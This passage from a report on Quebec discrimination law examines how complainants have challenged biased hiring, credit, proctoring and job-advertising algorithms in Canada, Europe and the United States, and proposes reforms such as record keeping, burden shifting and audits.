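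The court has to decide separately whether Facebook broke the law by letting advertisers exclude people and whether it did so by showing the advertisements to some groups more than others. The difference matters for other AI systems. An employer that ticks a box to show its advertisement only to people under 40 chooses to exclude people aged 40 or over, using a tool Facebook supplied. If the employer ticks nothing and Facebook's software shows the advertisement mostly to men because it predicts that men will click, no person chose to exclude women.

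Mireille would face a similar question about supplying the means if she named the vendor. Facebook, like the vendor, did not refuse anyone a job. If the court holds that a company can infringe the Quebec Charter by letting employers discriminate with its software, vendors of hiring tools will find it harder to argue that only their clients are responsible.

None of this has been decided yet. Facebook's owner, Meta, obtained several hundred documents from Beaulieu's account for the class period, including, to her surprise, all her private messages. It then asked for her data from before and after that period. The judge refused on 12 May 2026, calling the request a fishing expedition, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Beaulieu v. Meta Platforms inc*. More than seven years after Beaulieu began the case, it was still in pre-trial questioning.

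*Actualité jurisprudentielle de 2022 en commerce électronique*, a review of that year's case law, expected the case to reveal how Facebook manages its algorithms, apparently for the first time in Quebec. So far the case has revealed more about Beaulieu than about the algorithms. While it was pending, Facebook announced that it would extend its American limits on the targeting of job advertisements to Canada by the end of 2020, according to Top Class Actions' *Facebook monitoring ad discrimination in wake of Canada class action*. Those limits came from settlements with American civil liberties groups, so the Quebec lawsuit was at most part of the reason for the change.

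### Why a class action, and what one could do for Mireille

Beaulieu could have complained to the Commission for free, and Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads* reports that associations have since won a finding about Facebook's job advertisements from the French equality body. She probably chose the court because a class action has advantages that a complaint lacks. It covers everyone in the class unless they opt out, so she did not need written consent from thousands of strangers. Only the Superior Court can hear a class action, so she could not take it to the Tribunal. She also kept control of the case, whereas the Commission could have closed her file for insufficient evidence before anyone saw how the system worked.

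Time limits probably mattered too. The class period starts three years before the month she sued, which matches the ordinary limit for a civil claim. An application for a class action suspends the time limit for every member, including those who don't know about it. At the Commission, the three years would have kept running for every user who didn't complain.

Class actions also have funding, since lawyers typically work for a share of the award and Quebec has a public fund that helps with the costs. This arrangement favours claims by large groups against rich defendants. A firm that would sue Meta on behalf of millions of users would have little interest in 144 applicants to one retailer with a combined loss of 1.3 jobs. It might be interested in suing the vendor. If the tool scores 100,000 people a year with the same pass rates, about 14,400 minority applicants fail. On the same assumptions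 as before, they together lose about 128 jobs a year, worth about $1.3 million.

In a Quebec class action, a judge can order collective recovery if the evidence establishes the total loss accurately enough, even without knowing the identity of each member or the exact amount of each claim. The pass rates could supply that total, since they show that about 24 of the retailer's applicants lost out, but not which 24. The court could divide the money among all 144 or put it towards something that benefits them.

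It is uncertain whether a court would go that far. The vendor would object that 120 of the 144 would have failed anyway, so paying them would compensate people who lost nothing. Mireille could reply that the tool unfairly assessed all the applicants with penalised features, and ask for moral damages for that, separately from any wages.

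## What similar bodies abroad have done with complaints about algorithms

There appears to be no Quebec decision on a complaint like Mireille's, but equality bodies and courts elsewhere have dealt with several complaints about scoring, face detection and job advertising. Complainants did best when the program openly used a prohibited ground or had enormous effects, and neither is true of the tool Mireille complained about.

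### Programs that used age, sex or language openly

In July 2015 the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man who was trying to buy building materials online. He was a Finnish speaker in his thirties from a sparsely populated part of Finland. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that he asked the company to justify its decision. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman then took the matter to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, much as Quebec's Commission can take a case to the Human Rights Tribunal.

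A Finnish tribunal ruled against a company that had refused a man credit based on a statistical score. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring*, a summary by the network of European equality bodies, lists gender, age, language and place of residence among the inputs, and adds that nobody assessed the man's own finances. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish. The tribunal called this direct multiple discrimination, banned the practice and set a fine of €100,000, which the company would have to pay only if it continued.

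The ruling came on 21 March 2018, 32 months after the refusal. The man got no compensation because the Finnish tribunal had no power to award any. He also had to rely on a different authority, the Finnish privacy regulator, for a proper explanation. The European Data Protection Board's notice *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* reports that the regulator ordered the company to change how it processed data for credit assessments and to tell the complainant the logic behind its automated decisions.

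A Quebec complainant could probably win a case like this one, because sex, language and age are prohibited grounds and the exception for insurers does not extend to lenders. Quebec's Tribunal could also order the company to pay the complainant, which its Finnish counterpart could not do.

The American case against iTutorGroup was even simpler. The company hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China, and its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant gave her real date of birth and was rejected. She reapplied the next day, changing only her date of birth to a later one, and the company offered her an interview.

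She took this to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US federal agency that handles job discrimination, which sued the company in May 2022. In August 2023 iTutorGroup agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $365,000 to more than 200 applicants it had rejected in early 2020, or at most about $1,800 each. It also agreed to adopt anti-discrimination policies, train the people who screen applicants and invite the rejected applicants to apply again if it resumed hiring in the United States.

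The program in iTutorGroup, often cited as the first American settlement about AI in hiring, rejected everyone over a fixed age limit, a rule that doesn't require AI. A single pair of applications was therefore enough to expose it. A three-point deduction for a Haitian diploma would change the result for only a few pairs in a hundred, so Mireille would most likely have learned nothing from submitting one pair.

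### A student, her exams and the burden of proof

During the pandemic, Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics at VU Amsterdam, had to take exams at home with Proctorio, a program that checks through the webcam that a student is present. It sometimes failed to detect her face. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) reports that the program occasionally removed her from an exam with a message such as "face not found" or "room too dark".

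She complained to her university, which asked the vendor, Proctorio. The company replied that an external investigation had found nothing wrong with the software, but it never made that investigation public, according to *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute*, an article in Utrecht University's magazine DUB. Her university thought an unstable internet connection was a better explanation than her skin colour.

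Pocornie then went to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, with advice from the Racism and Technology Center, a Dutch non-profit. On 18 July 2022, a member of parliament asked the education minister about the case (Van der Laan and Dijkgraaf, 2022, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*). In December the Institute issued an interim ruling in her favour. She had described her own trouble with the program and cited research showing that face detection generally works less well on darker skin. The Institute considered this enough to presume discrimination. It gave the university ten weeks to prove otherwise (Privacy International, *Free University must prove anti-cheating software did not discriminate*).

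Under European equality law, a complainant who establishes facts that suggest discrimination shifts the burden of proof to the other side. Quebec law has no such step. Under *Bombardier*, Pocornie herself would have had to prove the connection with her skin colour, and a court might have treated the research as mere context. She had more evidence than Latif did, since the program had failed on her own face, but she could not have shown why it failed.

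Shifting the burden of proof to the university produced records that Pocornie could not have obtained alone. On 17 October 2023, the Institute ruled that the university had not discriminated against her through the software. It concluded from the login data that her skin colour had not caused the problems, which her glasses or internet connection could also explain. Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023) points out that the ruling leaves open the possibility that the software discriminates in other situations.

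The Institute did, however, hold that the university had discriminated in how it handled her complaint, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023). The university had let seven months pass and had relied on what Proctorio said about its own product. It apologised. A retailer that only forwards Mireille's questions to the vendor and passes on the answer would face the same criticism, although the Quebec Charter does not seem to impose a separate duty to handle an applicant's complaint with care.

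The final ruling drew some anger. *Why we should believe Black women more than we believe tech companies*, a commentary published that week, accuses the Institute of believing the companies over the woman they had harmed. The *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) from Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, treats the case as an example of how hard algorithmic discrimination is to prove.

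The criticism has some force, because one student's login records are weak evidence of whether a program discriminates. Suppose face detection fails on 2% of attempts by white students and 6% of attempts by Black students. A Black student would have about a 54% chance (0.94¹⁰) of no failures in ten attempts, so her record would often look normal. A few failures would not prove discrimination either, since white students have them too. The Institute would have needed the records of many students, along with their skin colour, to learn whether the software discriminated. But Pocornie's complaint concerned her own exams, and the login data were at least relevant to that narrower question.

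The case took about 15 months at the Institute, close to the 13.5 months that Quebec's Commission averages for investigated files. Proctorio announced in *Our commitment to our principles* that it was ending its contract with the university because of how the university had treated the student's complaint. The ruling did not require Proctorio to change its software for anyone else.

### Tests that needed no access to the algorithm

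The campaign group Global Witness studied Facebook's advertising software without access to its inner workings. It placed job advertisements, then used figures from Facebook's Ad Manager, the page on which advertisers follow their campaigns, to check who had seen them, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*.

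Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, a notice by the complainants' lawyers, gives two examples of the lopsided results. Women made up 97% of the audience for receptionist jobs, and men made up 96% of the audience for mechanic jobs. If equal numbers of men and women used Facebook, a woman would have been about 32 times as likely as a man to see the receptionist advertisement. The real proportions differ a little, but no plausible difference would explain a gap of that size. With Mireille's tool, by contrast, a minority applicant was 0.7 times as likely to pass, and the two sides could argue at length about whether that was chance.

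In June 2023, Global Witness and the women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann took these results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. They did not need to name a woman who had missed out on a particular job. The Institute ruled about 20 months later, on 18 February 2025. *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, by the lawyers at Prakken d'Oliveira, explains that the Institute held that the research created a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta had failed to refute.

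The Institute also said that Meta had a duty of care to monitor how far its algorithm reinforced stereotypes, and to counter this. Meta had not shown that it did so. The reasoning resembles that in *Ewert*, the case on the prison service's risk scores, but the Dutch body based the duty to check on equality law itself. A Quebec tribunal taking the same view would give retailers a strong reason to test their tools before anyone complained.

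The Institute's decisions are not binding, and it cannot impose fines or award damages, as Cursor's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* explained during the Pocornie case. Some reports therefore overstate the Meta ruling. HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*, for example, describes it as an order to change the algorithm. Respondents still take some measure in a little over three quarters of the cases in which the Institute finds discrimination. Public criticism may put more pressure on a university, which has to keep its students' trust, than on Meta.

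France's Défenseur des droits, an independent authority whose work includes handling discrimination complaints, came to a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. Global Witness had complained there too, with two French women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures. The decision describes a system that treats Facebook's users differently because of their gender, which amounts to indirect discrimination, according to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. The authority took about 28 months to decide.

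Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported that Meta rejected the decision, and Digital Watch reported that the company said it was assessing its options. The Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) states that the institution's decisions are not binding, so Meta was free to reject this one. The Défenseur can obtain information from private companies, make recommendations and send its analysis to a court that is hearing a case. If a company ignores a recommendation, the Défenseur can issue a formal demand with a deadline. If the company ignores that as well, the Défenseur can publish a special report in the official gazette that names the company.

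France's Défenseur des droits also rarely issues decisions with recommendations. In 2025, it received about 165,000 complaints and requests for information across all its fields of work and issued 100 such decisions. It relied far more on mediation, with about 60,000 attempts among the files it closed.

Quebec's Commission can seek a binding order from the Tribunal, which neither the Dutch nor the French body can do. But Global Witness would have found it harder to bring its complaint in Quebec. Under the rule on written consent, it would have had to find a woman willing to say that she had not been shown an advertisement, or persuade the Commission to act on its own initiative.

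The method also depends on the respondent releasing data that show results by group. Facebook reports the sex of an advertisement's audience because advertisers pay for that information, but no CV-scoring vendor publishes pass rates by race.

Secrecy is not an obstacle when a company asks for a ruling on its own algorithm. Breeze, a Dutch dating app, suspected that its matching algorithm put users with dark skin at a disadvantage, and in 2023 it took the question to the Institute. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2025) reports that the Institute found no direct discrimination, because the algorithm had no access to ethnicity or skin colour, but did find indirect discrimination in the algorithm's effects. The Institute did not decide whether Breeze could justify those effects, because Breeze hadn't asked. Few companies will volunteer for this, and those that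 do are probably not the worst offenders. Still, the Institute reached a finding about proxies without needing a complaint from an injured user or having to fight a hostile vendor for documents.

### Companies that say the software did not decide

Global Witness had sent similar evidence about job advertisements to Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission and asked it to investigate. The commission chooses its investigations and, unlike the Dutch Institute, does not rule on individual complaints. But it can pay for someone else's lawsuit, and it did so for a courier.

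Pa Edrissa Manjang, who is Black, delivered food for Uber Eats. Uber asked couriers for selfies through its app and compared them with a stored photograph, using Microsoft's face-recognition software. In 2021 Uber suspended his account, citing continued mismatches. He brought claims to an employment tribunal, including one of indirect race discrimination, with support from the British commission and the App Drivers and Couriers Union. The commission was also concerned that Uber had not told him clearly what was happening or given him an effective way to challenge it.

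Uber tried to have the claim thrown out and failed. In March 2024, before a final hearing, it paid Manjang an undisclosed sum. By then he was working for Uber Eats again. Uber maintained that a person reviews the results of its checks and that automated face verification was not the reason he had lost access. No tribunal decided whether that was true or whether the software made more mistakes with Black couriers. The settlement was a good result for Manjang, but it left the checks in use for other couriers.

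A complaint filed in Colorado in March 2025 immediately met the same kind of denial. The American Civil Liberties Union and other lawyers filed it with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC on behalf of D.K., a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for the software company Intuit and wanted a promotion. Intuit asked her to take a video interview on HireVue's platform. She says Intuit refused her request for captions made by a person, rejected her, and then advised her to practise active listening. Intuit denied the allegations, and HireVue said Intuit had not used its AI assessment in that interview.

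If HireVue is right, the case is about a missing accommodation and has little to do with AI. D.K. could still win, because refusing captions to a deaf candidate may be discrimination whether a person or a program scores the answers. But an applicant cannot tell whether a program is scoring her, so the complaint had to make an assumption about it. It would help Mireille to allege that the retailer's selection process as a whole disadvantaged her, so that her complaint doesn't depend on whether a program scored her.

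The same dispute is central to the largest American case, which is against Workday. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's recruitment software. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports Derek Mobley's claim that the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him. *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (WSB-TV, 2026) says Mobley is Black, over 40 and disabled. One rejection reached him at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied, which is a clearer sign than most applicants get that no person has read their CV.

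Mobley went to the EEOC first. It closed his file in November 2022 and gave him notice that he could sue, which he did in February 2023. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let the case go ahead. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but held that it might be liable as the agent of employers that had delegated part of their screening to it.

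Her ruling does not bind Canadian judges, but it is a reason for Mireille to rely mainly on section 16 against the vendor, and less on section 18, which covers employment agencies. It would also help Mireille to show what the vendor did for the retailer.

On 22 June 2026 Lin made two more rulings relevant to Quebec. Workday had argued that California's anti-discrimination law does not protect people outside the state who apply for jobs elsewhere. She disagreed because Workday allegedly took part in the conduct from its California headquarters, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday's argument also covered jobs in other countries, so a Montreal applicant might conceivably have a claim in California against a vendor there that the Commission cannot reach. She also let the plaintiffs argue that the software screens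 out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in their employment history. Neither ruling establishes that Workday discriminated. Workday denies it, saying that its technology assesses only qualifications and that it tests its products rigorously.

By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had opted in to the part of the case about age. In two filings on 10 November, Workday asked the judge to break up this group and to refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that employers make all the decisions, that they switch on and configure the disputed features, and that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 "there is no evidence" that its AI features scored them.

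The filings show how little nearly four years of litigation can reveal. Workday says that the data it handed over contain no ages, that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age, and that he declined to give an opinion on causation. Mireille's investigator would similarly lack data on race. The investigator could at least write to a thousand applicants and ask their race, whereas Workday says the proposed classes would include millions of people.

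Another of Workday's arguments seems weaker. Workday says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcome, a rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. But people join a lawsuit like this because employers turned them down, so their accounts would be alike even if the features had doubled the rejection rate. The useful comparison is between the pass rates of older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer, and the court would need the applicants' ages to make it.

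The judge is due to hear both sides on 9 March 2027. If the classes cover the whole period the plaintiffs want, some of the rejections will be six years old by then. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

### What happens when the commission changes its mind

In April 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley's claim that Workday could be liable. It would probably not have done so a year later. In an executive order on 23 April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, the American term for roughly what Quebec calls indirect discrimination. The EEOC had already removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website that January. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that the EEOC had told staff in an internal memo to close the remaining disparate-impact complaints by the end of the month.

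Congress had not changed the law, so a worker can still sue an employer over a neutral practice with unequal effects. Mobley's case went on because private lawyers were running it. But complainants lost the free investigator, a serious loss for people rejected by an algorithm, because almost everything they allege concerns effects. The EEOC could still bring a case like the one against iTutorGroup, whose program applied an explicit age limit, but it has given up cases involving a tool like Mireille's, which had race deleted from its inputs.

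The EEOC no longer pursues unequal effects, which can also weaken complaints from associations. In December 2022, Real Women in Trucking (2022), a group of women truck drivers, asked the EEOC to investigate "systemic gender and age discrimination" in Facebook's job advertisements. To the extent that such a charge relies on who saw the advertisements, the agency now has little reason to spend money on it.

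Quebec's Commission is better protected against a sudden reversal because it is independent of the government. But it can change its own priorities, as it did when it began leaving complainants to pursue more of the well-founded cases themselves. Nothing suggests that hostility to claims of indirect discrimination motivated that change, but the effect may be the same for a complainant who cannot afford an expert.

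In one respect, a Quebec complainant depends on her commission more than an American does. The EEOC gives people a notice that lets them sue whatever its view of their case, whereas Quebec's Commission can block access to the Tribunal, though not to the ordinary courts. D.K. also had a second agency to turn to, which Mireille does not, because Colorado has its own civil rights law and could continue with the case after the federal agency stopped.

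### How the cases compare

| Case | Who complained | What got past the secrecy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svea Ekonomi, Finland | A borrower; the Ombudsman took up his case | Scoring criteria that named the grounds | Ban backed by a conditional fine, 32 months after the refusal |
| iTutorGroup, US | An applicant; the EEOC sued | A second application with a later date of birth | $365,000 settlement, over three years after the rejections |
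| VU Amsterdam, Netherlands | A student, advised by a non-profit | A shift in the burden of proof, which produced login data | Lost on the software, won on complaint handling, in 15 months |
| Meta, Netherlands | Two associations | Facebook's own audience figures | Non-binding finding, in 20 months |
| Meta, France | Three associations | The same kind of figures | Non-binding finding, in 28 months |
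| Uber Eats, UK | A courier, backed by the equality commission and a union | Nothing that became public | Undisclosed payment, about three years after the suspension |
| Workday, US | Rejected applicants | Disclosure ordered in the lawsuit, without ages | Undecided; hearing in March 2027 |
| Intuit and HireVue, US | An employee, represented by civil liberties lawyers | Nothing at the time of filing | Complaint filed in March 2025 |

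Individuals won outright only where the program explicitly used a prohibited ground as a reason for its decision, and a public body argued each of their cases. The associations won without access to the algorithm because its effect was so large that they could easily establish a presumption of discrimination, which Meta did not rebut. Nobody in the table has yet obtained a ruling that a particular person lost or was denied a job because of a model with a modest bias hidden in its proxies.

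In four of the eight cases (VU Amsterdam, Uber Eats, Workday, and Intuit and HireVue), the other side denied that the software had caused the result. Mireille's retailer would probably do the same, so the Commission ought to secure the recruiter's logs before paying an expert to study the model.

Most of these bodies took longer than the Commission's average for an investigated file, and the cases that led to binding results took longest. The comparison is slightly too favourable to Quebec, because the Commission's average comes mainly from complaints about people rather than algorithms.

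The table does not give a success rate, because the cases that become public are not a representative sample. Campaign groups choose targets that make striking examples, equality bodies publicise their victories, and companies pay to keep settlements quiet. Many people never complain because they do not know they have a claim, as *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) also notes. US employers have faced little litigation over these tools, although surveys suggest that more than 80% use them, according to Claims Journal. If Svea Ekonomi had replaced sex and language with thirty shopping habits that predict them, the man who wanted credit for building materials would probably have gone to another shop instead of making the complaint that led to the Finnish case.

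## Ways to change the route or add to it

Some changes to the complaint route need only money or a decision by the Commission. For example, it could hire a statistician or start examining a popular scoring tool now. Others, such as a new burden of proof, would require the National Assembly to amend the Quebec Charter. A duty to keep old versions of a scoring tool would be one of the cheapest changes, and it might help Mireille most.

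### Keeping the records

A manager who rejects an applicant may not know his own reasons, and nobody can rerun his decision with one detail changed. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argued that software could make discrimination easier to detect than in human decisions, provided the law makes companies keep the material an examiner would need. Existing rules don't require companies to keep all of this material.

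| Rule | What the company must keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec's private-sector Act | Personal information it used for the decision | One year |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Logs that the system generates automatically | Six months |
| California's employment rules, since October 2025 | Data from automated decision systems, along with other personnel records | Four years |

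None of these clearly requires a working copy of the model. A Quebec complainant has three years to file, and an investigated complaint takes another 13.5 months on average, so keeping each version for five years would cover most cases. A vendor that updates its model every month would have 60 versions to store, which would fit on a phone if each took up a gigabyte.

The duty is harder to meet if the tool runs on a language model that another company hosts, because the vendor can't store a copy of the model and the host may retire it within a year or two. The vendor could at least keep its instructions to the model, each CV as the model received it, and the model's answer. It could also run a fixed set of matched CVs through every version and keep the results. After a version was retired, those results would still show whether it had penalised a Haitian diploma.

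A duty to keep test results would give companies another reason not to run tests, so the law would have to require the tests too.

### When the deployer cannot explain the decision

Good records don't help much if the complainant still has to interpret them. Quebec could borrow a rule that the Court of Justice of the European Communities made in 1989 for an opaque pay system. At Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, men earned 6.85% more than women on average, and employees could not tell how the company had set their individual pay supplements. The court held that when a pay system totally lacks transparency, a woman only has to show that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees. The employer then has to prove that it does not discriminate.

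Under a similar rule, Mireille would produce the pass rates or a re-scored CV, and a retailer that couldn't explain its ranking would have to prove that race played no part in it. The argument for this rule is that the retailer chose the tool, so it should bear the consequences of not understanding it. In *Bombardier* the Supreme Court of Canada refused to presume discrimination from a general social context, but it was interpreting the present Quebec Charter, and the Assembly could amend the Charter to include a narrower presumption.

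The trigger for shifting the burden would need some care. Suppose it were a minority pass rate below 80% of the majority's. A fair tool that gives everyone a 40% chance of passing would fall below that line by chance about one time in four with 80 majority and 20 minority applicants, and about one time in sixty with 800 and 200. For small employers, the law should therefore require more evidence than a ratio, such as an expert's test showing that the tool penalizes a CV when one detail is changed. An employer with a good explanation would lose little by having to give it, though it might have to pay an expert to find one.

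A milder version may not need new legislation. In 2012 the European court ruled on the case of Galina Meister, an engineer of Russian origin whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview or any reasons. The court held that she had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that the company's refusal to disclose anything could be one factor in presuming discrimination. Quebec's Tribunal can already infer facts from circumstantial evidence, and it could conceivably treat a retailer's silence the same way.

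In 2022 the European Commission made a broader proposal, under which companies that withheld evidence about AI in damages claims would be presumed to have breached their duty of care. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 for lack of agreement.

### A technical unit and routine audits

The Commission spends about $104,000 for each of the 68 employees who handle complaints. A unit of three data specialists at $150,000 each would cost $450,000 a year, or about 6% of that spending. The same sum would pay for nine outside examinations at $50,000 each, far more than the Commission seems likely to need soon. The unit would therefore be poor value for money if it only examined tools in response to complaints.

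The better argument for a specialist unit is speed. With an in-house specialist's help, an investigator could ask for the right model version on the day the complaint arrives, and would notice when a vendor hadn't answered the question she asked. The Commission could share the unit with the privacy regulator and the ombudsman, who deal with similar software, but the three would first have to settle what confidential information they may exchange.

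A unit would also make routine audits possible. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited several vendors of AI recruitment tools with their agreement and published its findings in November 2024. The audits did not depend on applicants complaining or knowing that the tools existed. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and some guessed people's sex and ethnicity from their names. The regulator made almost 300 recommendations, and the vendors accepted all of them at least in part.

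Quebec's Commission could start by examining the tools that score the most people in the province. Ten examinations a year would cost about $500,000. The Commission would probably learn most by summoning records from vendors who won't volunteer for an audit.

### Associations and vendors

British Columbia's Human Rights Code lets someone complain on behalf of a group or class without belonging to it, though the tribunal can refuse a complaint that would not serve the group's interests. With a similar rule in Quebec, a Haitian community association could challenge the retailer's tool before finding a rejected applicant. The association could ask for the tool to be tested and changed, but anyone who wanted compensation would still have to come forward.

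The European court reached a similar conclusion in 2008, in a case that Belgium's equality body brought against Feryn, a company that installed garage doors. A director had said publicly that the company would not hire immigrants as fitters because customers didn't want them in their homes. The court held that this statement could be discrimination even though nobody could identify an applicant whom Feryn had rejected.

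Some associations would bring weak cases against well-known companies to get publicity. This risk seems tolerable because Quebec's Complaints Committee would still decide whether the evidence was sufficient.

The Assembly could amend sections 16 and 18 of the Quebec Charter to name companies that supply tools for selecting people. That would settle whether Mireille can complain about the vendor, but it would not help her collect money in Virginia. A more practical rule would forbid organisations in Quebec from using such a tool unless their contract gives them the scores, a preserved copy of the model and a test account for investigators. The Commission could enforce this rule against the retailer. One small client can't get these terms from a vendor, but if every client in the province needed them, the vendor would have good reason to put them in its standard contract. Some vendors might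 instead stop selling in Quebec, because a market of nine million people may be too small to justify the extra work.

### Going straight to a tribunal

Two other provinces have removed the stage at which Mireille could lose her case because the Commission failed to get the records. British Columbia abolished its commission in 2003, and Ontario took individual complaints away from its commission in 2008. Complainants in both provinces now file directly with a human rights tribunal. Since 2019, British Columbia has again had a human rights commissioner, whose office does not handle individual complaints. Ontario's commission can still hold inquiries and bring its own cases, and a publicly funded legal centre helps some applicants.

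An applicant who goes straight to a tribunal keeps control of her case. In Ontario, each side has to hand over every arguably relevant document before the hearing, including documents that hurt its own case. If a party asks, the tribunal can appoint someone to gather evidence, so a person in Mireille's position could request an expert to examine the tool. But the tribunal can refuse, and without an expert she would have to read the model documentation on her own.

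The record on delay is discouraging. Ontario's tribunal had a backlog of about 9,000 cases by the early 2020s, equal to roughly two or more years of new applications. In British Columbia, the number of complaints roughly doubled during the pandemic, and some complainants have waited years. Quebec's 13.5 months is short by comparison, but that figure excludes time at the Tribunal.

Direct access isn't to blame for all of this. Ontario's tribunal lost many experienced adjudicators after 2018, and British Columbia's received a flood of complaints about masks and vaccines. Ontario's old commission was also slow, which was one reason for the reform. Success rates are hard to compare too, because a tribunal open to every complainant will dismiss many cases that Quebec's Commission would have closed earlier. The time limit may matter more for people harmed by hidden software. Quebec gives complainants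 three years, while Ontario and British Columbia give them one, though a tribunal can sometimes accept a late case.

Quebec could keep the free investigation and open the Tribunal to people whose evidence the Committee finds insufficient. If one in five of the 248 files the Committee closed in 2024–25 had gone to the Tribunal, it would have received about 50 more cases, a lot for a court that gave 16 judgments in the Commission's cases that year. A narrower exception, for complainants who lacked enough evidence because the respondent or vendor had not kept or supplied it, would add fewer cases and fit Mireille's problem better.

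### The privacy regulator's fines

Unlike the Commission, Quebec's privacy regulator can impose a penalty itself. If a company fails to tell someone about a fully automated decision, the penalty can reach $10 million or 2% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The regulator can also prosecute serious offences, for which the maximum fine is $25 million or 4% of turnover. It can order a company to change its practices, and it can demand documents from people to whom the private-sector Act doesn't apply, which might help with a reluctant vendor.

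These amounts are far larger than discrimination awards. In the *Gaz Métropolitain* case, the Tribunal gave each woman at most $10,000 for a lost chance, a thousandth of the regulator's $10 million. Penalties for automated decisions can be much larger still. *Décisions automatisées*, from France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, reports a sanction of nearly €825 million against Uber.

But the money goes to the state, and the regulator enforces privacy law. A retailer that sends every applicant a proper notice owes no penalty for the notice, even if it keeps using a biased tool. Public bodies also face much weaker sanctions, because the regulator can't impose administrative penalties on them and the maximum fine in a prosecution is $150,000. The regulator's sanctions would help complainants most by making companies disclose that an algorithm was involved.

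### Assessments before anyone is scored

In November 2024, the Law Commission of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission published *Évaluation de l’impact de l’intelligence artificielle sur les droits de la personne*, a free questionnaire for organisations that build or use AI. It is based on Ontario and federal law, but any organisation in Canada can use it for any algorithm.

The first part establishes what the system is for, whom it could harm and whether the organisation could reach the same goal without it. Nine questions then determine whether the system is high-risk, based on where the organisation will use it and whom it will affect. The system at Mireille's retailer would probably count as high-risk, because hiring is on the list of sensitive areas and a system counts even if it only produces a score or sets priorities for someone else's decision. The retailer would then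 have to ask whether the tool has a disproportionate effect linked to a prohibited ground, whether it can justify that effect, and whether disabled people can get an accommodation. The second part covers remedies such as disclosure, better data and audits.

The two commissions recommend assessing a system during design, before a vendor releases it to buyers, within 90 days of any major change, and every year. A vendor that makes a major change every month could release two newer versions of a model before the first version's assessment was due. The commissions also want a team with expertise in technology, law, human rights, business and advocacy, which a small retailer will not have. The vendor is better placed to do most of this work, but it doesn't know who will apply to the retailer.

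The tool is voluntary, and following it does not protect an organisation from liability. The lack of protection seems right, because if a completed questionnaire were a defence, the retailer would have a reason to fill it in as favourably as possible, and Mireille would have to disprove the answers.

Quebec already requires companies to assess the privacy risks of any project to acquire or overhaul an information system that handles personal information. The National Assembly could fairly easily add discrimination to that assessment.

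Making a check compulsory doesn't mean that companies will do it, as New York City's hiring law shows. Since July 2023, employers there have had to get a recent independent bias audit, with results by sex and race, and publish a summary before using certain automated hiring tools. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) looked at 391 employers and found audit reports for only 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Quebec's privacy law gives employers a similar way to avoid its requirements, because they apply only to decisions based "exclusively" on automated processing.

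### European law after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies recruitment tools as high-risk, so vendors will have to document how they built and tested them. Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, obtain that documentation when they need it for their work. If they can't determine from it whether someone has broken equality law, they can ask the authority that supervises the AI market to organise a technical test. Quebec's inquiries Act doesn't clearly allow an investigator to require such a test.

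Nobody knows yet how well Article 77 works. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, to 2 December 2027. Until companies have to write the documents, an equality body may have few to request.

Two EU directives from 2024 deal with the equality bodies themselves, and the postponement doesn't affect them. Member states had until 19 June 2026 to give these bodies independence, adequate resources, and powers to inquire into discrimination and take part in court cases. The preamble mentions AI and says the bodies should have the staff and technology to assess automated systems. Quebec's Commission already has most of the legal powers, but it could take from the directives the idea that a legislature must give an equality body enough money to use them.

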